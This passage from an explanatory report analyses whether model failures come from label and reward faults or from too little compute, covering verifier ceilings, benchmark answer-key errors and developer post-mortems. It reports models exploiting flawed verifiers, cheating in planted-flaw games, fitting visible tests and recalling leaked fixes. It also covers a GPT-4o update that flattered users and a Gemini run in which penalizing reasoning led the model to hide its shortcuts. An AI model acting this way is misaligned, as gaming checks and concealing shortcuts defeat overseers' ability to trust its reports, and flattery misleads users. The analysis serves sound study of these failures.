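Whether a training choice affects speed or the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then undid them one at a time. Most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. A low ceiling can therefore come from a fault in the training program, even when nothing is wrong with the labels or rewards.

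Khatri and colleagues did not vary reward accuracy. If Rad and colleagues are right that random errors only slow learning, such errors should increase M without changing the ceiling on true performance. Exploitable false positives would raise R, because R counts every answer the verifier accepts, so the fitted ceiling might overstate true performance.

It is also hard to tell from a short run where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a formula in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and never levels off. Both fitted the training data very well. Performance usually levels off only late in training, beyond the budget of most teams. Predictions were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

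### Larger reward models and judges

Spending compute on the reward can make it less flawed, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found with larger reward models. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar benefit when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of the medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 4.8%, measured against the majority vote of the three strongest judges.

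That difference grew during training. The share of new credits that all three strong judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

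But a stronger judge still has to apply the criteria it is given. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's answers when they compared the two without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many of the criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning something, so a model could score higher by adding more material. Fixing that requires better criteria, which a larger judge would not supply.

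### Why repeated sampling hits a ceiling

A developer can also use a flawed checker after training, by having the model attempt a question repeatedly until the checker accepts an answer. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p. The checker accepts correct answers at its true positive rate, TPR, and wrong answers at its false positive rate, FPR. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability p × TPR, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) × FPR. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

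p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. With p = 0.2, TPR = 1 and FPR = 0.1, an accepted answer is correct 71% of the time. Making ten attempts instead of one raises the chance of getting an accepted answer from 28% to 96%, but resampling can raise accuracy from 20% to at most 71%. A model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt would be more accurate than this one, however many times this one resampled.

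Halving the false positive rate would raise the ceiling to 83%, and doubling the model's success rate would raise it to 87%. If the checker's errors are random, running it twice on each answer would raise the ceiling to 96%, because only 1% of wrong answers would pass both times. If its errors are systematic, the second check gives the same result as the first and the ceiling stays at 71%.

When questions vary in difficulty, extra attempts can make the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose that, with the same checker, each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on half the questions and a 2% chance on the rest. After one attempt at each question, 78% of the accepted answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, every question eventually gets an accepted answer, but only 54% of them are correct because most of the accepted answers to hard questions are wrong. If a wrong answer does as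 much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy is to give up on a question after three attempts.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on short Python problems. It used the original tests of two benchmarks as the checker and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests while being wrong. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

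The models are now old, and a minority of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. For some model families, the share of wrong programs also grew slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number of attempts was much higher. The ceiling applies regardless of these details, as long as the attempts are independent and the checker accepts some wrong answers.

Coding agents usually see which tests failed and revise their program, so their attempts are not independent. This feedback can help them fix real mistakes, but also fit the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues found that longer searches did not reliably close the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, and in several settings the worst gaps widened. Claude Code, one of the agents they tested, had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points under three different search methods.

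### Guessing when "I don't know" scores zero

A reward can encourage bad behaviour even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so always guessing gives a model the highest average score.

Reinforcement learning would push a model towards guessing even if it never reasoned about the score. If one of eight answers is a lucky guess and the others are wrong guesses or "I don't know", GRPO gives the lucky guess an advantage of +2.6 and each of the others −0.4. This penalizes admitting ignorance as much as giving a confident wrong answer, and more training on the same reward keeps reinforcing guessing.

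A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability q of being right scores q − (1 − q)c on average. Guessing raises the expected score only if q is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is more than 75% sure.

### Do the strongest models cheat most?

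In comparisons between models, cheating does not simply rise with capability. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted flaws. Two capable models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stood out because they seldom cheated and often won without cheating. However, Højmark and colleagues note that the evaluation group METR detected more cheating in another capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

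Neither result isolates the effect of capability, because the models also differ in their rewards, safety training and much else. A company that trains a more capable model may also have spent more on fixing its rewards. A controlled test would train models of different sizes on the same flawed reward, as Mahmoud and colleagues did on a small scale.

Low cheating rates in one set of tasks may not carry over to another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict how often it cheated in another. Rates varied widely even between games with the same type of flaw, partly because some flaws were easier to discover and exploit.

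## What do investigations of real failures blame?

Controlled experiments can measure how a label or reward fault affects a model, but not how often such faults cause failures in practice. The evidence on how often they do is much weaker than the experimental evidence. It comes from interviews with people who build machine-learning systems and from the accounts that developers publish after a model misbehaves.

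### What practitioners report

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, East and West African countries and the United States who worked in high-stakes fields such as health, conservation and lending. The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes a chain of harmful effects later in a project. According to *Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI*, a set of notes on the paper, 49 of the 53 interviewees (92%) had experienced at least one cascade, and 24 (45.3%) had experienced two or more in one project.

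The study was about data practices, so its figures don't compare data problems with other problems, such as a shortage of compute. A project can also survive a data cascade, and a data problem doesn't have to involve wrong labels. For example, a team that collects scans from only one hospital has a data problem even if every label is correct.

In 2024, RAND, an American research organization, studied more broadly why AI projects fail. For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, its researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers from industry and academia, all with at least five years' experience. The technology news site TechSpot lists five leading causes of failure. The most common was that people in the business misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem they wanted AI to solve. The others were a lack of the data needed to train a good model, a preference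 for the newest technology over users' real problems, poor infrastructure for managing data and deploying models, and choosing problems too hard for AI.

Too little training compute is not on the list. It could still be an underlying cause of some of these failures, since a problem that is too hard for one model may be easy for a larger one.

The most common cause resembles a flawed reward, in that the model is built to optimize something other than what people wanted. In one of RAND's examples, business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They want the price that earns the most profit, but the engineers build an algorithm that finds the price at which the most units sell.

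### Why interviews cannot settle the cause

A count of problems in failed projects means little without the same count for successful ones. Suppose 80 of 100 projects fail, in line with an estimate RAND quotes, and 92% of the failures have a data problem. If 92% of the successful projects have one too, the failure rate is 80% with or without a data problem. If only 46% of the successful projects have one, the failure rate is 89% with a data problem and 37% without. Interviews about failed projects alone can't distinguish these cases, because the figure is 92% in both.

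Even the second pattern would not prove that data problems cause failure, because a badly run company may have both poor data and poor management. Interviewees also know only what their own teams tried, so an engineer who never had ten times the compute cannot say whether it would have rescued the project. And people tend to see other people's mistakes more clearly than their own. RAND interviewed engineers and data scientists, who mostly blamed the way others had defined the problem, whereas executives might have blamed the engineers.

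Watching a project as it happens avoids some of these difficulties. Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues spent about four years embedded with software developers at a multinational fashion company, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Karunakaran points to early interactions between developers and other employees as a source of failure, which fits the most common cause RAND found. But the study covered only one company, and observers, like interviewers, cannot rerun a project with better labels or more compute.

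### The update that flattered users

Developers of frontier models can investigate more directly, because they have the rewards, the training data and earlier versions of the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour largely to a change in the rewards.

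OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings can favour agreeable responses, so the new reward probably made the flattery worse.

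A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w, the honest answer's total is 1.0 + 0.2w and the flattering one's is 0.7 + 0.8w. The honest answer has the higher total only when w is below 0.5, so raising w from just below 0.5 to just above it makes training favour flattery, even if neither reward changes.

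OpenAI's tests before release mostly missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. Ratings were one of the measures in the user trial, so the trial could share the bias of the reward it was meant to check.

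After monitoring the released model for two days, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block them.

Responses became more balanced again after the rollback, which is good evidence that something in the update was at fault. Scale is an unlikely explanation, since both versions were GPT-4o and OpenAI's account never mentions model size. But the update had also changed the use of memory and added fresher data, and the rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it doesn't show which one was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter, earlier account, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Retraining the update without the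 users' ratings would have tested that claim directly.

### How a personality reward spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that took months to trace. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the two words asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal habits. These increases did not look alarming, but GPT-5.4 brought a larger one, and an investigation followed.

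The first clue was that mentions of goblins clustered in one optional personality, "Nerdy". It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI took this as evidence against a general internet trend, which would have spread more evenly. The clustering did not yet point to a faulty reward, because the Nerdy instructions asked for playful language and might have produced goblins on their own.

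The investigators then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that answered the same problem with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The words thus resembled the triggers in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, though nobody had planted them. The comparison does not show that the words themselves earned the extra reward, since playful outputs may have been both better examples of the style and more likely to mention goblins, but the effect on training would be much the same either way.

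The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only when the model was given the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI suggests that the habit then passed into later training through the model's outputs. Developers reuse some outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

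OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the words. Model size was not among the explanations OpenAI considered. The evidence for the reward is stronger than in the GPT-4o case because investigators compared outputs for the same problems. However, OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, or say how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from reused outputs.

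Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that discussion of why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning relies mostly on qualitative arguments. It proposes a way to measure each pressure that training puts on a trait, which could turn accounts like OpenAI's into quantitative estimates.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

In Google's case, the reward covered text it should have excluded. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. The run did not contribute to any production model. Google found the effect when it went back to the run to estimate what such training does.

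*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging the run by how often the model used words about shortcuts would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

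Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other one. It is weaker evidence about the model's use of shortcuts, which might have increased anyway. Google's remedy is to avoid penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. Scale was never a serious candidate, because the comparison tested the penalty's effect by changing whether it took the reasoning into account.

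### Which failures get a post-mortem

OpenAI and Google blame rewards in all of their accounts, but we cannot conclude from these that rewards cause most failures. A faulty reward can produce a sudden, odd change that users complain about and developers need to explain. A model that is too small makes more mistakes of the usual kinds. Its developers probably expected that from a scaling law, and they usually respond by training a bigger model rather than rolling the small one back or apologizing publicly.

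This difference could greatly distort a count of published reports. Suppose 80 of 100 disappointing models were too small and 20 had faulty rewards. If developers publish an investigation for half of the models with faulty rewards but only one in 50 of the small models, they will publish ten reports about faulty rewards for every 1.6 about size. About 86% of the reports would then be about faulty rewards, which caused only 20% of the disappointments.

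Some faults are also easier to trace than others. Investigators could search for the word "goblin", count it in every version of the model and compare rewards for outputs with and without it, but a shortage of parameters leaves no such word to search for. Companies may also prefer to publish faults that are funny or already fixed.

The bias can also hide label errors. If annotators mislabel night-time cats in both the training and test photographs, measured accuracy looks fine and no one investigates. A search for incident reports would also miss shortages of scale that researchers report in scaling studies. Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that Gopher had too many parameters and too little data, for example, was in effect a post-mortem, but they published it as a scaling study.

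### Counting every wrong answer

Researchers can avoid this selection by classifying all of a model's errors on a test, not only the failures someone chose to investigate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this for 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Across all 18, an AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%.

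The classification looks fairly reliable. A second AI judge assigned the same cause to 84% of the failures and put the visual share at 72%, although people only spot-checked the labels. Wrong answer keys explain little of the result, since the first judge marked just 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct or defensible. That figure was measured after Kelly and colleagues had discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions for ambiguity, inaccurate answers or similar flaws.

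The 73% still doesn't describe the errors that people meet in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 58% of the final questions include an image. Weak models also affect the figure more because they make more mistakes. By the published error rates, the two weakest models gave about a third of all the wrong answers, and the best gave about 1%.

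More importantly, "visual perception" describes the skill that failed without explaining why the model lacks it. A model might miscount mugs because it has too few parameters, because it processes images too coarsely, or because its training captions seldom gave exact numbers. The first cause would be a lack of scale, and the last would be a flaw in the data.

Longer reasoning did little to fix one model's failures on visual tasks. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model got all 16 attempts right across four versions of a question. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, this rate rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. This result concerns compute used for answering, so it is weak evidence about compute used for training. The best model scored 90.2% on the visual tasks and the weakest 4.1%, but the two differ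 in size, data and training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the gap.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) found that models with better overall scores were not better at every visual skill. GPT-6 Astra came first in more skills than any other model but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, eight models all failed the same 16% of the 2,876 items in all three runs, including 61.8% of the counting items. *HumanSightBench* treats these shared failures as stronger evidence of a common limit on ability than errors confined to one model. But shared failures could also come from faults in similar training captions, or from a wrong answer key, which would make every model appear to fail the same item.

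## Could the test be wrong and not the model?

When several models fail the same question, the answer key may be wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 5,406 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the key was wrong on 63 of the 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was correct on 61. Those 63 questions are 1.2% of the total. The true share could be higher, because this comparison misses questions where the models and the key give the same wrong answer.

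### What a wrong key does to a score

If 5% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 95%. A model with true accuracy a scores about 0.95a if it almost never makes the same mistake as the key. Two models with true accuracies of 98% and 99% would therefore score about 93% and 94%. The second model makes half as many mistakes as the first, but the improvement looks minor because measured error falls only from 6.9% to 6.0%.

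Ambiguous questions also add random error to a comparison between two models. Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 questions have two defensible answers, the key lists only one, and each model picks between them at random. Luck on those questions would typically shift the gap between the models by about five questions in either direction, while the better model's real lead on the other 950 is only nine or ten questions.

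### Errors in ten well-known test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was the first systematic study of label errors in test sets. It covered ten datasets: six image, three text and one audio. An algorithm flagged labels that contradicted a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example. For two very large datasets, the workers reviewed only a random sample. They could choose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the recorded label, the researchers counted it as an error.

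About half of the flagged labels were errors. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. ImageNet's error rate was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images.

Experts reviewed 1,000 ImageNet images that the algorithm had not flagged, one from each class, and found problems with 16% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put ImageNet's real error rate closer to 20%. But in more than half of these cases, the picture fitted two labels, so the recorded label was incomplete rather than false. Only 3.2% of the reviewed images clearly belonged to a different class.

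### When correction reverses a ranking

Northcutt and colleagues found that removing the label errors they had identified barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers. Some rankings reversed when they looked only at images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, the large network NASNet ranked first and the small ResNet-18 ranked last when scored against the original labels. When scored against the corrected labels, ResNet-18 ranked first and NASNet 29th.

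Mislabelled images made up only 2.9% of the test, too few to affect the overall result. To imitate a noisier dataset, Northcutt and colleagues raised that share by removing correctly labelled images at random. When it reached 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 when the share of mislabelled images rose by about five percentage points.

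A larger network can fall behind like this if it has learned the annotators' habits from the training labels. Suppose the annotators label most night-time cats as dogs. The larger network has learned to do the same and recognizes only 20% of night-time cats, while the smaller one has not and recognizes 60%. On ordinary photographs, the larger network is right 90% of the time and the smaller one 88%. The smaller network is then more accurate overall if night-time cats make up more than about 5% of the photographs. If the test used the annotators' labels as the correct answers, the larger network would still appear better.

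This explanation fits the results, but Northcutt and colleagues did not check it against others, such as the possibility that developers had tuned the larger networks to the faulty test. The choice of images may also exaggerate NASNet's fall. The algorithm used a ResNet-50 to flag ImageNet labels and suggest replacements, so networks whose predictions resemble the ResNet-50's probably score better on the selected images.

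### Harder questions, more wrong answers

Few people can check the answers to tests written for the strongest models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* because leading models already scored above 90% on tests like MMLU. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain.

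One of the wrong answers in the key concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question was how often drafts are accepted when the same model does both jobs. In theory they always are, but according to the key, some are rejected because of small numerical differences between computer routines.

These figures do not mean that 73% of HLE's answers were wrong. Some repairs changed only the written explanation, which does not affect scores, and a question marked uncertain may be sound. The change in scores gives a better idea of how much the errors matter. Zhai and colleagues published results on the text-only questions for seven models, four of which are shown here.

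| Model | Original HLE | Repaired HLE | Changed questions before repair | Changed questions after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or recorded answer changed. For most models, the overall gain was about a quarter of the gain on these questions, which implies that the changed questions made up about a quarter of the text-only test.

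The repairs did not change the order of the seven models on the full test, but they narrowed some gaps. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The score gains may be somewhat overstated, because models also helped to find errors and propose repairs. If the experts favored the models' answers in doubtful cases, scores would rise even where the original answer key was correct.

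The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced their own refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, replaced the original with it in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but on the knowledge half Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. Artificial Analysis gives no error rate for the old questions and no scores for the same models on both versions, so its results do not show how much the refinement changed scores.

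FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, also had a high error rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The revision affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest set. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version, though some errors may have been less serious. Epoch AI does not give scores from before and after the revision.

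Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before its release. An early second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six problems with missing assumptions, according to an article on the wiki systems-analysis.ru. That is at most 23% of the sample, so even a second expert review may have missed many errors.

### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

Errors in coding tests can raise or lower a model's score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software repair tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

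The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the program. In one task, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working repairs that used any other name. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for. One such task described a single bug in a mathematics program, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

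The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks were sound, 82 impossible tasks would limit a perfect, honest model to 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Models may therefore have had less than three points left to gain, while someone who took 100% as the ceiling would have seen progress slowing with about a fifth of the tasks left to solve.

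Leaked solutions pushed scores up. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, the model's written reasoning drew on release notes that mentioned a feature the tests required but the instructions omitted. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the instructions for some tasks. Those 31 tasks alone account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

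OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. It published no corrected scores or rankings for either benchmark.

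The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, so a 30% share of broken tasks does not cap scores at 70%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too weak, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers called this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A model might also pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the original fix.

When a test makes both kinds of error, models' scores move closer together. Suppose 20% of tasks reject every repair and 10% accept any repair. A model that solves nothing scores 10% and a perfect one scores 80%, so a real difference of 100 points appears as 70. A model that really solves 80% of tasks scores 66%. The average score could stay about right if the two kinds of error balanced, but the test would still accept some wrong programs and reject some correct ones.

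### A plateau that more compute cannot move

Scores on a popular test often level off at 90% to 95%. Developers then tend to call the test saturated, blame the remaining errors on the answer key, and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked whether that explanation is right in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They gave several models questions from 15 such tests and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer keys, removed badly written questions, and called the revised tests "platinum" benchmarks.

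The key explained most of the errors on some tests and few on others.

| Test | Questions sampled | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (primary-school mathematics) | 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

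Almost every model still made mistakes on most of the cleaned tests, and some of those mistakes were systematic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was asked how many six-seat buses a school needed for 4,422 students. It correctly worked out 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there were a remainder. When Vendrow and colleagues wrote more problems of this kind with a prime number as the answer, Claude made the same error 20% of the time. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time.

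Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, but leading models are still less reliable than a single score suggests. The five best models in the test by Kelly and colleagues averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every version of a question correctly on repeated tries. Anyone who blames a plateau on label noise without checking the questions can therefore miss real faults in the model.

The opposite mistake is to treat the plateau as a limit of scaling. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute halves a model's true error, but 5% of the answers in the test's answer key are wrong.

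| Compute | True error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 16% | 20.2% |
| 10× | 8% | 12.6% |
| 100× | 4% | 8.8% |
| 1,000× | 2% | 6.9% |
| 10,000× | 1% | 6.0% |

The last tenfold increase halves the true error, as the first one did, but lowers the measured error by less than one percentage point. A scaling law fitted to the measured errors would level off at 5%, even though the true error is still falling towards zero. Correcting the training labels could not lower the measured error below 5%, so this plateau is not evidence of errors in the training labels.

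## How can a label or reward fault be told apart from a shortage of compute?

Once a team trusts its answer key, it can look for the cause of the remaining errors. Some tests take a person an afternoon and others require retraining the model, so it makes sense to start with the quickest and stop when the cause is clear.

### Reading failures, and some successes

The easiest test is to pick about 100 failures at random and sort them by apparent cause. For a classifier, this involves finding the training examples most like each failure. If those examples have contradictory labels, the cause is probably inconsistent labeling. If they all have the same wrong label, the cause is probably a systematic labeling error. If their labels are correct but there are few of them, the model may need more data. If there are many correctly labeled examples, the model may be too small or badly trained, or the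 input may lack the necessary information.

The counts give an upper limit on how much a repair can help. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of cases, and 30 of 100 sampled failures trace back to contradictory labels. Fixing those labels would remove about six percentage points of error. With a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 40%, and the gain between four and eight points.

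Reading only the model's failures misses cases where the model repeats a wrong label. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in the standard collection for testing document classifiers. The pages fall into 16 categories, such as letters and invoices, and about 10.5% had the wrong label. The best published model agrees with the labels on 98.8% of test pages. If the test pages have the average error rate, the model must have repeated a wrong label on at least 9.3% of test pages, and these were all counted as correct. Its true accuracy would then be at most 90.7%.

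A small sample of successes would have exposed this, because 31.3% of the pages labelled as letters were mislabelled. But whoever checks the sample also needs a rule for what counts as a letter. The original release did not define its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write definitions before they could call any label wrong.

Language models can sort far more cases than a person can. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, had a small model summarize the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, then grouped similar summaries into 14 strategies. However, *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that language-model judges assigned error labels more often than human experts did. A person should therefore sort some of the same cases independently before anyone relies on the totals.

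### Does error still fall with size and data?

The next test is to train smaller versions of the model and see how error changes. A team might train models with a sixteenth, a quarter and all of the parameters, with each size trained separately on a sixteenth, a quarter and all of the examples. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times examples, so the eight smaller runs together use about 72% as much compute as the largest.

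If error on trusted labels still falls as the model grows, a larger model should help. If it falls only as the data grows, the team needs more examples, or cleaner ones. Random label errors look much like a shortage of data in this test, because more labels help in both cases.

Three model sizes are enough for a rough estimate of the error floor. Suppose each model is four times as large as the last, and their errors are 20%, 14% and 11%. The first step cut the error by 6 points and the second by 3. If each further step halves the gain, the remaining gains add up to 3 points and the floor is 8%. But if the middle model's error had been 13.5%, the estimated floor would be 9.4%, and if it had been 14.5%, the estimate would be 4.9%. Half a point is well within the usual variation between training runs, so a team should repeat the runs or add more sizes before trusting an estimated floor.

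Even a clear plateau does not identify its cause. On RVL-CDIP, where 10.5% of the labels are wrong, published scores for BERT, which reads only the text on a page, are 89.8% for the base version and 89.9% for the large version, which has about three times as many parameters. LayoutLM, which also uses the page image and the position of each word, scored 94.4% in both sizes with the same labels. BERT stopped near 90% because it lacked information about how the page looked. The label errors cannot have been the cause, even though BERT's scores were close to 89.5%, the share of labels that are correct.

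This flatness is common on RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach list both a base and a large version for 12 model families. The large version scored only 0.12 points higher on average, and in four families it scored lower. Switching the program that extracts text from the scans had a much larger effect, changing the same network's accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points. A fault in the training program can also cause a plateau, as Khatri and colleagues found with imprecise arithmetic in a model's final layer.

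It helps to draw a separate error curve for each category of input. If error keeps falling in categories with clean labels but has levelled off in those with many wrong labels, the labels become a much more likely explanation. If error has levelled off in every category, the team should check the inputs and training settings first.

### Labelling the same items twice

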